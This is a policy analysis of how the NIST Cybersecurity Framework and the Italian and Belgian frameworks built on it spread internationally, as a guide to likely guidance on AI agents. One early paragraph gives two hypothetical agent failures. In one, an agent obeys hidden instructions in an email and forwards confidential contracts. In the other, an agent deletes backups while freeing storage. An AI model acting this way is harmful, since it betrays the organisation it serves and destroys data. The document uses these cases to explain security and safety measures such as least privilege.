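# How voluntary national cybersecurity frameworks spread between countries, and what that predicts for guidance on AI agents

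## Voluntary frameworks and how they cross borders

A voluntary cybersecurity framework is a set of security practices that a government publishes but that is not legally binding in itself. A technical agency usually writes it, either a standards institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a national cybersecurity centre. It is meant for the people who run security in companies, hospitals and ministries. Since 2014, when NIST released the first version of the best-known framework, many governments have published their own, and have translated, rewritten, signed or ignored one another's. Some have now begun to write similar non-binding guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction. How far the cybersecurity frameworks spread, and where they stopped, is evidence about whether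 different countries' guidance on AI agents will become similar.

One entry in NIST's framework covers software inventories. NIST explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the inventory should include AI. A company needs an inventory because it cannot repair an outdated program it does not know it runs. The entry names an outcome and leaves the method open. A control is the concrete measure an organisation uses to achieve the outcome, such as a scanning tool that lists every program on every laptop each night, or a spreadsheet that one employee keeps up to date. NIST prefers outcomes because many different activities can achieve them, whereas a prescribed process limits the user.

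Governments sometimes choose a voluntary framework over a law because the agency with the expertise, such as NIST, is not a regulator. A law also needs a legislature to pass it and an inspectorate to enforce it, while an agency can revise guidance on its own and write one text general enough for both a bakery and a power company. That generality also makes the guidance easier to adopt abroad. NIST (2024) describes the outcomes in the current version of its framework as neutral between sectors, countries and technologies, so a foreign ministry can use them without adopting any American statute.

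NIST does not certify organisations against its cybersecurity framework, has no plans to start, and leaves each organisation to decide how to measure the results, so nobody knows with much confidence whether the framework works.

A framework can be voluntary as published and still be mandatory for some of its users. A 2017 executive order made NIST's framework mandatory for US federal agencies, and some companies require it of their suppliers, though the text is the same for everyone. How such frameworks spread depends in large part on who requires their use.

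### Why governments began to write about AI agents

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent with access to a company's mailbox, files and payment system can send messages, delete files and pay invoices itself, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checks. This is the main reason governments that already had guidance on software and on AI in general gave agents separate attention.

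NIST has no immediate plans to change the core of its cybersecurity framework for AI. It points out that existing entries already cover software inventories, monitoring of outside suppliers' AI tools, patching of the systems that run AI, and staff training. But it is also preparing a profile that applies the framework to AI, and a set of adjustments to its more detailed catalogue of controls. So even the agency with the most widely known framework has found the general text insufficient by itself.

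Guidance on AI agents mixes security, which means keeping attackers out, with safety, which here means keeping the agent within its task. If a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent that sorts the mailbox follows them and forwards confidential contracts, that is a security failure. An agent that deletes the backups when an employee asks it to free up storage space has failed on safety, since no attacker was involved. Least privilege, the old security rule of giving a user or program only the access its task needs, would have limited the damage in both examples. Some other measures help mainly with one concern. Checking who sent an instruction, for example, does little to stop an agent from misreading a legitimate one. Two national documents can therefore both be described as covering the risks of AI agents even if one is largely about attackers and the other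 largely about agents' mistakes.

### Degrees of spread

A framework's "spread" to a country can mean anything from a mention in a footnote to a legal duty to follow it. It is useful to distinguish seven degrees of spread.

| Degree | What happens in the second country | What changes for an organisation there |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An agency names the foreign framework in a guide or policy paper | It has a pointer to further reading |
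| Translation | Someone puts the text into the local language | Staff can read it |
| Adaptation | A national body reuses much of the text and adds its own content | It has a domestic document to work from |
| Joint signature or co-ownership | Agencies of several countries issue one text under all their names, or maintain it together | The same advice applies at home and abroad |
| Reference in a binding rule | A law, regulator or public buyer names the document as a requirement or as accepted evidence of compliance | Following it becomes a duty, or the easiest way to meet one |
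| Mutual recognition | The government agrees to accept another country's label, certificate or test result | One assessment serves two markets |
| No uptake | Nothing | Nothing |

The rows are not stages that every framework passes through. For example, a government can sign a joint text without translating it, or write a foreign standard into a procurement rule without adapting it.

In practice, countries refer to voluntary frameworks much more readily in policy documents and guidance than in binding law. The Law Library of Congress's *New Law Library Report Examines Cybersecurity Laws of Several Countries* describes a 2023 survey of ten countries, including Belgium, Poland, Brazil, Japan and Saudi Arabia, chosen because NIST's framework was available in one of their languages. The researchers found no direct reference to the framework in any of the ten countries' cybersecurity laws, but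 found several in policy papers, technical reports and guidance for particular sectors. They searched only for explicit references and say that comparing content might reveal more influence.

NIST's page for international users defines an adaptation as a version that substantially references the framework's language and content but adds new, original material, and it lists documents from Israel, Italy, Scotland and Uruguay. NIST has not verified the accuracy of the framework's translations, so a translated version may carry no official guarantee from anyone.

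Political scientists have built finer scales. Benson and Jordan (2011), in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research*, recount how the scholar Richard Rose ended up with seven categories ranging from photocopying to selective imitation, to which others added failed transfer and non-transfer. These scales rank transfers by how much of the original they keep. For voluntary frameworks, whether anyone has to follow the text matters at least as much. A country can translate a framework faithfully without making it binding on anyone, or bind every supplier to a ministry with a single line in a purchasing rule.

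In the European Union, the binding rule is often NIS2, a 2022 directive that requires organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cybersecurity risk. Directives take effect through national laws, so each member state has some room to decide how organisations can show that they have done enough, and it can name a framework for this purpose. The most generous version is a presumption of conformity, a legal rule that an organisation meeting the named framework complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. This gives companies a strong reason to follow a framework that is still voluntary in itself.

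### Three levels of convergence

Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome: the degree to which the policies of different states become more alike. Neither guarantees the other. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) notes that policies can converge because governments facing the same problem independently arrive at the same answer. For example, two countries that both tell companies to keep a software inventory may each have noticed that companies lose track of software. Shared wording or numbering is better evidence of borrowing than a shared idea.

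Countries can converge on topics, on specific requirements, or on acceptance of each other's evidence, and agreement on topics does not guarantee the other two. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each publish guidance on AI agents with a chapter called "Know which agents you run". Country A recommends an automatic register that is refreshed every 7 days, names a responsible person for every agent, and is checked by an outside auditor. Country B recommends a written list that a manager reviews and signs every 365 days. A crosswalk, which is a table matching the items of one framework to those of another, would record the two chapters as a match because they cover the same topic. Yet a company that followed B's guidance exactly would fall well short of A's, and A's auditor would not accept its signed list as evidence.

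Holzinger and Knill measure the degree of convergence as a fall in the standard deviation of countries' policies over time, and its direction as a shift in the mean. With only two countries, the standard deviation is half the difference between them. If country A has a review interval of 7 days and country B has one of 365, the mean is 186 days and the standard deviation is 179. If B shortens its interval to 31 days, the mean drops to 19 and the standard deviation to 12, so the countries have converged towards the stricter end. If A instead relaxed its interval to 341 days, the standard deviation would also be 12 but the mean would be 353, so the countries would have converged to the same degree with a very different result for security.

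Few requirements are measured in days, and Holzinger and Knill warn that for many policies nobody can say which direction counts as upward. The exercise is still useful because it makes us compare what an organisation has to do. But agreement on that doesn't settle what counts as evidence. With intervals of 7 and 31 days, A may still refuse to accept a manager's signature. Conversely, a government may accept a foreign certificate even though the rules behind it differ from its own.

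Holzinger and Knill also caution that a subgroup of countries can converge on a point far from everyone else, so an alliance or regional bloc can grow more uniform while the world as a whole becomes more varied. They limit their analysis to the policies governments adopt, because adoption is a poor predictor of implementation. Identical guidance in two countries is therefore weak evidence of what companies in either one do.

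### Why one government follows another

Research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another, identifies four mechanisms. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) defines them for antismoking rules in American cities. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews a very similar set of four theories for policies that move between countries.

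A government learns when it adopts a policy because the policy seems to have worked elsewhere, and imitates when it adopts a policy to resemble the governments that already have it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett replace imitation with a broader category, social construction, in which expert communities and international organisations shape governments' ideas of what a proper policy is.

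Competition means that one government's choices change the economic payoff of another's. A town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to a town that allows it. Competition can also encourage adoption, as when neighbours gain from uniform infrastructure. This seems more likely for cybersecurity frameworks, because a country whose exporters already follow a foreign framework can spare them a second round of paperwork by accepting it at home.

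Coercion means that a more powerful party pressures a country to adopt a policy by threatening sanctions or attaching conditions to aid. It should be rare among voluntary frameworks. EU law is harder to classify, because member states must carry out directives even if they object. But Benson and Jordan point out that member states must first approve such measures in the Council, and it is debatable whether a government can be coerced by a rule it voted on. Holzinger and Knill avoid the problem by putting legal obligations of this kind in a separate category, international harmonisation.

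These distinctions are harder to draw in practice than on paper, as Shipan and Volden admit, and cybersecurity makes them harder still. Learning requires some sign of success, and hardly anyone measures whether a framework reduces successful attacks. Shipan and Volden suggest that where success is hard to observe, policymakers may treat wide adoption without later abandonment as a sign of it. A government that reasons this way is learning in a sense, but from the outside this looks the same as imitation. Adoption alone will seldom reveal the motive, so researchers need the officials' own explanations, the timing, or the names of the drafters.

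A separate model, the norm life cycle, describes how motives change as a practice spreads. In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs (states or other actors that promote a new standard of behaviour) try to persuade others to adopt it. The tipping point comes when they have persuaded enough states, often put at about a third of the total, including those whose participation matters most. Many norms never reach this point. In the second stage, the cascade, governments join quickly and with little domestic pressure, because they want legitimacy or dislike being the exception. In the last stage, the norm is so widely accepted that nobody debates it. The model suits standards based on ideas of what is right better than technical checklists, so for frameworks it is most useful where a government presents a security practice as something responsible states do.

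### The trouble with studying famous frameworks

Studying only the frameworks that spread is a known way to get the wrong answer about what makes frameworks spread. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) call this pro-innovation bias, and they measured it using interstate compacts, which are agreements that American states can choose to join. Compacts are useful here because the failures are on record. Of 43 national compacts, eight had 41 or more member states, 20 had ten or fewer, and five had a single member and so never technically took effect.

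The researchers ran the same statistical model on the 19 compacts with at least 20 members, the kind of sample diffusion scholars usually choose, and on all 43. The influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large among the successful compacts as in the full set, and the influence of a policy's complexity looked more than four times as large. The number of earlier adopters, by contrast, had almost twice the effect in the full set. The involvement of professional associations had no observable effect among the successes, but a significant positive one once the failures were included.

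Compacts between states and cybersecurity frameworks are both ready-made templates that a government can take or leave, so studying only well-known examples can mislead in both cases. The comparison has limits, since the two are different instruments and the compact study applies its results only cautiously even to ordinary legislation. Still, a study of five well-known frameworks could easily make company support or a good reputation look decisive when dozens of forgotten documents had both. Including frameworks that no other country took up, and countries that passed over a framework their neighbours adopted, would help avoid this mistake. Such cases are harder to find because governments announce what they adopt but rarely what they decline. For example, NIST's page for international users names the governments that adapted its framework, but there is no corresponding list of those that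 read it and decided not to use it.

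## The US NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published the first version of its cybersecurity framework on 12 February 2014, after a year of work with hundreds of companies, universities and public agencies. It wrote the framework for critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, transport networks and other essential services, and originally called it the *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Organisations in other sectors soon began to use it too. Help Net Security's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* reports more than half a million downloads by the fifth anniversary, including over 267,000 of version 1.1, released in April 2018. Nobody knows how many of those who downloaded the framework went on to use it.

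NIST published the larger revision, version 2.0, on 26 February 2024. NIST took critical infrastructure out of the title and added a part on governance, which covers how an organisation's leaders make decisions about cyber risk and fit them into its wider risk management. National Law Review also describes a new searchable catalogue that helps organisations see how their existing measures correspond to the framework.

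In the United States the framework soon gained some legal force. The 2017 executive order made federal agencies use it. Bloomberg Law's *Revamped Cybersecurity Guidance Is Map for Regulators, Companies* reports that several states have since written it into law, in some cases as a safe harbour, which shields a company from certain legal claims if it took specified precautions. Under Ohio's 2018 law, for example, a company that reasonably conforms to the framework, or to one of several other standards, can use this as a defence if it is sued over a data breach. Ohio doesn't require companies to follow the framework, but those that follow no recognised standard can't use this defence.

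Regulators can also use the framework against a company. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors about its security, and cited the company's self-assessment against NIST's standards as evidence. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

### How the framework is built

The main part of the framework, which NIST calls the core, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, which are one-sentence descriptions of an outcome. The software inventory is subcategory ID.AM-02, where ID stands for Identify, AM for the asset management category, and 02 for the item's number within that category. Version 2.0 has 106 subcategories, up from 98 in version 1.0, which had five functions.

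NIST links each subcategory to informative references, which are passages in existing standards that describe how to achieve the subcategory's outcome. Organizations around the world already used many of these standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security management. A company that has used one of them can therefore match its existing measures to the framework instead of starting again.

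The framework also provides profiles and tiers to help an organisation apply the list. A profile records which subcategories the organisation achieves now and which it wants to achieve, so that it can plan its work to close the gap. Tiers describe how well it manages cyber risk overall, from the lowest, where staff mostly react to problems as they come up, to the highest, where they keep adjusting their procedures based on experience.

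This structure makes the framework easy to borrow. Each subcategory is one short, general sentence, so it is easy to translate. The codes can stay the same in every language, which lets a company in Milan and its parent in Chicago look up the same item. A national body that wants its own version can change the lower layers and keep the upper ones, for example by adding domestic laws to the references, ranking the subcategories by importance or attaching detailed requirements to them. NIST reused the layered pattern in 2023 for its AI Risk Management Framework.

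New versions create problems for governments that have borrowed from the framework, however. In version 2.0, NIST withdrew or moved some old items and published a table showing where they went. A government that has copied the old codes into a regulation must either amend it or keep using codes that NIST has dropped.

### Translations, diplomacy and company support

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency produced the first translation of the framework, into Japanese. Italian, Hebrew, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese versions had followed by June 2019, according to NIST's *Picking Up the Framework’s Pace Internationally*. By April 2023, the framework had been translated into nine languages.

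NIST had not checked the accuracy of earlier translations, but it took more control of the translations for version 2.0. In April 2025, NIST's *Translations* page listed 11 translations of the new version, all labeled official US government translations. NIST's contractor, TaikaTranslations, made six of them and reviewed the other five, which came from a staff member at the Japanese agency, a member of a Taiwanese standards committee, a Greek chapter of a professional association, someone at the University of Tennessee, and an individual named Bachir Benyammi. A translation is therefore weak evidence that the government of a country where people speak the language is interested in the framework, since an enthusiast may have made it in their spare time or NIST may have paid for it.

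NIST's staff also promote the framework in person. Help Net Security reports that in the year before the framework's fifth anniversary they met representatives of nine countries, including Mexico, Bermuda, Saudi Arabia and Israel, to encourage them to use it or use it more. They often travel with the help of the US Department of Commerce's International Trade Administration, which supports American exporters. Its staff organised a visit to Brazil in September 2018 that ended in an event with more than 70 people from government and industry. NIST returned in May 2019 for a second round table and a workshop that Brazil's military cyber command hosted.

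This work has continued with version 2.0. In *NIST's International Cybersecurity and Privacy Engagement Update*, Mahn lists cybersecurity dialogues in late 2024 with Japan, the Philippines, Poland and Singapore, some of them held with the State Department. Mahn also lists meetings that the trade agency arranged with the Polish government and companies. NIST had earlier presented its work at official dialogues with the EU in December 2023 and South Korea in January 2024.

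US negotiators also wrote the framework's risk-based approach into trade agreements. In Article 19.15 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, the three governments recognise that risk-based approaches may work better than prescriptive regulation. Each promises to try to use such approaches, and to encourage its companies to use them, to identify and protect against cyber risks and to detect, respond to and recover from incidents. Those five verbs were the names of the framework's five functions at the time, in the same order, although the article does not mention NIST. The United States and Japan agreed an almost identical clause in their 2019 digital trade agreement. Because the governments promised only to try, it would be hard to show that one had broken the promise by regulating in detail.

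American companies also helped spread the framework. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, produced the Portuguese translation with the Brazil-U.S. Business Council and announced it in March 2019, during a visit by Brazil's president. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and the Organization of American States, an intergovernmental body, published a white paper on the advantages of NIST's method.

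BSA, a trade association of software companies, wrote a model national cybersecurity policy. It urges governments to align their rules with internationally recognised standards, including the NIST framework, and to avoid creating their own. BSA says it will evaluate governments' proposed policies against this model. Its members have a commercial interest in common standards, because a company that sells the same software in 50 countries saves money if all 50 accept the same security practices. The model policy also opposes rules that would make companies store data locally or hand over source code.

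It is hard to tell how much this promotion achieved. Italy published its adaptation in February 2016, more than two years before NIST stepped up its foreign contacts. Amy Mahn, who works on international policy at NIST, said in 2023 that people had found the framework valuable and approached NIST about translating it, according to Nextgov's *Global Appeal of NIST Cyber Framework Leads to Multiple Translations, Possible Updates*. Some of the promotion therefore followed existing demand. NIST's 2019 account devoted more space to Brazil than to any other country, but four years later Brazil's cybersecurity laws still did not refer directly to the framework.

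### The search for NIST's name in foreign laws

The finding on Brazil comes from the Law Library of Congress survey *Impact of translations of the NIST cybersecurity framework* (2023), which examined whether translating the framework had affected other countries' regulations and policies. The survey covered Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The researchers searched each country's cybersecurity laws first, then its policy documents and guidance. Some countries had only one or two relevant acts, while others had a collection of laws and sector rules.

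The researchers found several references to the framework in guidance and none in law, which is decent evidence that legislators don't name it. This is weaker evidence about the effect of translation, because they did not look at any countries without a translation. If those countries showed the same pattern, translation would seem to make little difference. The search also predates the October 2024 deadline for EU members to write NIS2 into national law, so the results may be out of date for Belgium, Bulgaria and Poland. Belgium has since given legal weight to its CyberFundamentals scheme, which builds on the framework.

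A search by name also misses borrowed content. A ministry can copy the framework's functions, codes and whole sentences without mentioning NIST, or cite a domestic document that took them from NIST years earlier. Italy was not among the ten countries, but its rules are a good example of this.

### The adaptations NIST lists

NIST's page for international users lists four national adaptations, which are quite different kinds of document. Israel's *Cyber Defense Doctrine 2.0* offers the whole economy a method for managing cyber risk. Uruguay's agency for electronic government maintains a national framework, and NIST lists version 4.0 of it. Italy's version, the best documented of the four, began as a university-led project.

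Scotland adapted the framework into a public sector plan for 2017 and 2018, which the Scottish government wrote with an advisory board on cyber resilience. The plan keeps enough of the framework's language for NIST to list it. It is aimed only at public bodies and their partners, and it sets out actions for them to take by the end of 2018, whereas NIST's framework lists outcomes without deadlines.

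NIST lists Switzerland's minimum standard for information and communications technology among other resources on the page, not as an adaptation. The Swiss office responsible for the country's essential supplies wrote it as a recommendation, mainly for operators of critical infrastructure. The classification is a poor guide to influence, since Mahn writes that Switzerland has been using the framework and that the Swiss and US governments have discussed further work on version 2.0.

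Japan is not on NIST's list of adaptations either. Its main contribution is translation, and companies there have used the framework through the Japanese Cross-Sector Forum, an initiative that the telecoms company NTT presented at a NIST conference in 2018. But Mahn named Japan and Italy as countries that had built NIST's guidance into national policy. That is consistent with the Law Library's results if the policy is guidance and not law. It also means that NIST's list does not show everywhere the framework has had an effect.

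### From NIST's list to binding rules in Italy

Italy took about ten years to move from a voluntary framework based on NIST's to a legal duty for thousands of organisations, and its officials documented the process clearly.

Italy's first step was the *National Cyber Security Framework* of February 2016, which a research centre at Sapienza University of Rome and a national laboratory run by a consortium of universities produced with public bodies and private companies. In *2015 Italian Cyber Security Report*, Albertini, Armenia and colleagues (2016) explain that they chose the American text because cyber threats call for alignment between countries, and because a shared structure makes it easier for companies to align their security internationally. They do not claim that the American framework had reduced attacks in the United States. Their reasoning is closer to the version of competition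 in which neighbours gain from uniform infrastructure than to learning from results.

They kept NIST's core with its 98 subcategories, and the profiles and tiers. They added three things, mainly with Italy's many small manufacturers in mind:

- Priority levels tell a company what to do first. As Angelini, Ciccotelli and colleagues (2020), in *Italian National Framework for Cybersecurity and Data Protection*, describe them, a high-priority action greatly reduces the exposure to a threat, its probability or the damage it would do, and the company should take it however complex it is. Medium-priority actions also reduce one of these and are simple to carry out, while low-priority ones are complex and costly.
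- Maturity levels describe more and less thorough ways of achieving the same subcategory.
- A contextualisation is a ready-made selection of subcategories, with priorities and maturity levels, for one industry or type of company. The 2016 report includes one for small and medium-sized firms.

The authors stressed that the framework was voluntary and not a standard. But they expected that regulators might make some basic controls compulsory in regulated sectors, and suggested that following the framework would help a company show it had taken due care. A second edition in February 2019 added data protection, after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018.

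Binding rules followed in April 2021, when Italy's prime minister issued a decree for organisations inside the "national cybersecurity perimeter", a group the government selects for its importance to national security (Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2021). According to the preamble, the government started from the national framework, adjusted it to the perimeter, and gave each measure the code of the corresponding subcategory. Organisations had six months to adopt some of the measures and 30 months for the rest. They also had to report the most serious incidents within one hour and others within six. BSA's model policy advises against fixed reporting deadlines, so the Italian government adopted NIST's structure without following all the recommendations of its corporate supporters.

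In 2025 the two research bodies published a third edition with Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which the government created in 2021. Federico Pontani, a consultant at the accounting firm EY, writes for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new edition closely follows NIST's version 2.0 and adds nine privacy controls. The framework remained voluntary.

That same year ACN used it to put NIS2 into effect. In April 2025 ACN issued a determination, a binding administrative act, with security measures for "important" entities and a longer set for the more critical "essential" ones. More than 20,000 Italian organisations fall under the rules. ACN replaced the act in December 2025 with its *Determinazione del Direttore Generale dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale*, which has applied since 15 January 2026. The law firm CMS, in *ACN Issues New Determinations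 No. 379907/2025 “basic obligations” and no. 379887/2025* (2025), found no radical changes.

ACN built the framework into its measures. Its reading guide, *Linee Guida NIS Specifiche di base* (2025), explains that each measure has a code and a description, which correspond to a subcategory of the national framework, and one or more requirements, which state what an organisation must do. ACN even kept the words "cybersecurity" and "organisation" to match the framework's titles, and a footnote in the annexes explains that they mean "IT security" and "NIS entity", the agency's usual terms.

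The English draft that Italy prepared for the EU's notification procedure, ACN's *Determination of the Director General of the National Cybersecurity Agency*, contains the measures for important entities. Five of them show how the two layers fit together:

| Code | Outcome from the framework | What ACN adds |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02 | Keep inventories of software, services and systems | The inventory must include open-source and custom applications, and those reached through an interface |
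| ID.RA-05 | Use threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact to understand risk | A documented assessment at least every two years, approved by the board |
| PR.AA-03 | Authenticate users, services and hardware | Multi-factor authentication on at least the most relevant systems, depending on the risk assessment |
| PR.AA-05 | Manage access rights under least privilege and separation of duties | Administrators and ordinary users must have separate accounts with different credentials |
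| PR.DS-11 | Create, protect, maintain and test backups | Regular backups, with offline copies for at least the most relevant systems |

The middle column is NIST's in substance, and the right-hand column is Italian. ACN set 37 measures with 87 requirements for important entities, and 43 measures with 116 requirements for essential ones. All 43 carry NIST codes, so ACN made only about 41% of NIST's 106 subcategories compulsory for essential entities. It used none of the nine privacy controls added in Italy. ACN tends to set more requirements for essential entities under the same code. PR.DS-11, for instance, has two requirements for important entities and five for essential ones, including periodic tests to check that backups can be restored.

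Yet the determination's preamble and articles do not name NIST. They credit the national framework to the two Italian research bodies and ACN, so the Law Library, using its method, would have recorded no direct reference to NIST.

The Italian rules also show the problem with copying NIST's codes. The 2021 decree puts the people responsible for security under ID.AM-6, a code from NIST's version 1.1. The 2025 determination puts security roles under GV.RR-02, because NIST had since created the Govern function. An organisation subject to both sets of rules has to work with two versions of NIST's numbering.

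ACN gives organisations 18 months to adopt the measures after it tells them they are on its list. For those it notified in April 2025, the deadline fell in October 2026. Organisations that first joined the list in 2026 have until 31 July 2027, under a further *Determinazione del Direttore Generale dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026).

An American manufacturer with an Italian subsidiary on the list would recognise every code in the annex, and probably already has a software inventory and a risk assessment. But if it assesses its risks every three years, it breaks the two-year rule, though NIST's text sets no interval. The determination also has no clause that accepts a NIST profile or a foreign audit as proof of compliance. Italy and the United States have converged on topics and much of the wording, but much less on specific requirements. These rules bring them no closer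 to accepting each other's evidence.

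## Belgium's CyberFundamentals

Belgium's cybersecurity agency started from the same American text as Italy, but built a certification scheme around it. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), which answers to the prime minister, released the first version of CyberFundamentals, or CyFun, in 2023. Any organisation can use it for free, and can also pay an independent assessor to check its work and issue a certificate. Belgian law gives that certificate legal weight. Romania and Ireland now own the scheme jointly with Belgium, and CCB counts Croatia among the countries that have adopted it.

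### How the scheme works

CCB took the structure of CyberFundamentals from the NIST framework. It also drew on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security; the CIS Controls, a prioritised list of defences from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit; and IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as the computers that open valves in a water plant. CCB used data on successful attacks as well, and Financial Forum's *CCB cyber security CyberFundamentals Framework* traces the scheme's "key measures" to incidents in Belgium.

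The scheme has three main levels, Basic, Important and Essential, and an entry level, Small, for very small organisations with no experience of cybersecurity. Financial Forum counts 34 measures at Basic, 117 at Important and 140 at Essential. An organisation finds its level with a selection tool, based on its sector, size, exposure to attack and the harm an incident could do. In slides by Klykens (2024), who works on the scheme at CCB, the tool gives three points for size to large organisations, two to medium ones and one to small ones. The organisation then rates how thoroughly it carries out each measure, and passes if its ratings reach set thresholds.

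This is the main change from the American original, where each organisation writes its own target profile, so two similar hospitals can end up with different lists. In Belgium, CCB writes the target, which gives an assessor a definite list to check against.

According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB, 2025), the 34 measures in Basic cover about 82% of common types of attack, Important covers 94%, and Essential, which has 106 more measures than Basic, covers all of them. CCB checked the measures against attack profiles from its own emergency response team. This is evidence that the list contains suitable defences for each type of attack, but it is only weak evidence of how often attacks fail at organisations that use the measures. CCB also chose some of the measures with past attacks in mind, so a good match is not surprising.

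### From last to first

Belgium had done badly with the EU's previous cybersecurity directive, NIS1 (2016), and was the last member state to put it into effect. CCB blames divided responsibility, because each sector had to interpret the rules for itself. In 2019, for example, the healthcare sector decided that it had no essential providers, so no hospital had to comply. The pandemic began the next year, and criminals attacked hospitals. The government later gave CCB a central supervisory role.

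NIS1 applied to just over 100 Belgian organisations in seven sectors, while NIS2 applies to more than 4,000 in 18. Despite the wider scope, Belgium was the only country to fully transpose NIS2 into national law before the deadline of 17 October 2024, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Belgium breaks new ground in NIS2 transposition* (2025).

By then CyFun had existed for about a year, so the government could name it in the new rules. A royal decree lists two frameworks that organisations can use for their assessments, CyFun and ISO/IEC 27001, according to *Adoption of the NIS2 Royal Decree* by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB). Naming a framework makes updates easier than copying its codes into the legal text, as Italy did. When CCB released a version of CyFun matched to version 2.0 of NIST's framework in October 2025, it could announce that it would accept both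 CyFun versions for a while and then only the new one. More than 80 experts and organisations had reviewed the draft, according to CCB's *CyFun® 2025 is here!* (2025).

### What the certificate is worth in Belgium

In Belgium, essential organisations under NIS2 must undergo regular assessments, while important ones can volunteer. An organisation that passes a CyFun assessment gets a presumption of conformity. De Smedt (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirms that certification brings this presumption. The certification body Brand Compliance says that verification, a lighter check, can also bring it at the Basic and Important levels.

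The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the organisation to the inspector. An inspector might overturn the presumption by pointing to a successful attack or an untested backup.

Besides CyFun, Belgian law recognises only ISO/IEC 27001 certification. De Smedt, de France and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity 2025*, report that people generally consider CyFun cheaper and less burdensome. CADE's *Belgian cybersecurity authority outlines NIS2 assessment requirements for essential entities* describes a notice from CCB to essential organisations. Whether they choose CyFun, ISO/IEC 27001 or an inspection by CCB itself, they must have measures equivalent to CyFun's Essential level by 18 April 2027, unless their own risk analysis justifies a lower level. An organisation that falls short may have to show that it already meets the Important level and plan to reach Essential by 18 April 2028.

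About 1,500 essential organisations had registered by October 2025. They don't have to use CyFun, but they must meet its level of security unless they can justify a lower one. A Belgian energy company that holds an ISO certificate and never uses CyFun, for example, still has to meet that level.

The scheme also affects companies that NIS2 does not cover. The directive makes the organisations it covers responsible for their suppliers' security, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium recommends in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium* that they require a label or certificate, such as CyFun's, in supplier contracts. A small payroll firm could therefore need a CyFun label to keep a hospital as a customer.

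The CCB told the security software company TheGreenBow that 70% of the businesses concerned use CyFun. It did not say how it measured this, and "use" could mean anything from reading the self-assessment to holding a certificate. Still, high uptake is plausible because CyFun offers businesses a legal advantage, a lower price and free tools.

### The same scheme in Ireland

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends CyFun as a way for organisations to meet NIS2, but its *Cyber Fundamentals* warns that the scheme is optional and "not a statutory presumption of compliance". NCSC sets out what organisations must achieve in its own draft list of risk management measures, and treats CyFun as one way to achieve it. NCSC also accepts ISO/IEC 27001 and IEC 62443, among others.

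Suppose a food company has subsidiaries in Ghent and Cork, each subject to its own country's NIS2 law. Both implement the same CyFun measures and get certified. The Belgian authorities must presume that the Ghent subsidiary complies. The Irish regulator could treat the Cork subsidiary's certificate as strong evidence of compliance, but could also ask for more.

Part of the difference is timing. Ireland still had no NIS2 law in August 2026, when The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported that the country could face EU fines for the delay. Without that law, a presumption of compliance had no legal basis. Ireland also had no certificates to recognise, because a national certification system takes 18 to 24 months to set up, by the NCSC's estimate. The NCSC expects certification to be available by 2027.

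Irish regulators may close some of the gap later. According to NCSC's FAQ, each sector's regulator decides whether a CyFun certificate brings a presumption of conformity. The regulator for public administration, which is part of NCSC, already prefers the scheme. An Irish government department could therefore get something close to the Belgian benefit while an Irish dairy does not.

### Romania, Croatia and the countries outside

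Romania was the first country to join Belgium. The Belgian government's news site, news.belgium.be, announced the partnership in February 2025. The effect on Romanian companies is less clear. De Smedt and colleagues (2025) wrote that Romania had explicitly recognised CyFun certification under its own law, but NCSC says that only Belgium has put the scheme into legislation and that Romania is still working out how to use it in practice.

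Romania's own rules leave it unclear whether the country borrowed from CyFun. The government passed its NIS2 law as an emergency ordinance at the end of 2024 and left the details to later orders, the first of which took effect in August 2025, according to CMS's *Romania launches orders to implement the NIS2 framework*. In January 2026 the Romanian cybersecurity directorate published draft rules with self-assessment tools at three levels: basic, important and essential. CyFun uses the same names, but "important" and "essential" are also NIS2 terms, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing. A summary by Cluj IT, a Romanian technology group, does not mention CyFun. It suggests that an organisation's result will probably affect how closely the directorate supervises it and how often it is audited, which is different from a presumption that it complies.

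The evidence on Croatia is weaker. CCB told TheGreenBow in late 2025 that Croatia had adopted the scheme, without saying what adoption involved. Easy Cyber Protection, which sells software for CyFun, lists Croatia, France and Portugal as only evaluating it. CCB is probably better informed than a vendor, but it also uses "adopted" for Ireland, where the scheme has no statutory force, so the word may not imply legal force in Croatia either.

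| Country | Position on CyFun | Legal effect for an organisation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Author and co-owner | Presumption of conformity |
| Ireland | Co-owner, recommends it | None in law; regulators may accept it as evidence |
| Romania | Co-owner | Sources disagree |
| Croatia | Adopted, according to CCB | Unclear |
| France | Considering it | None known |
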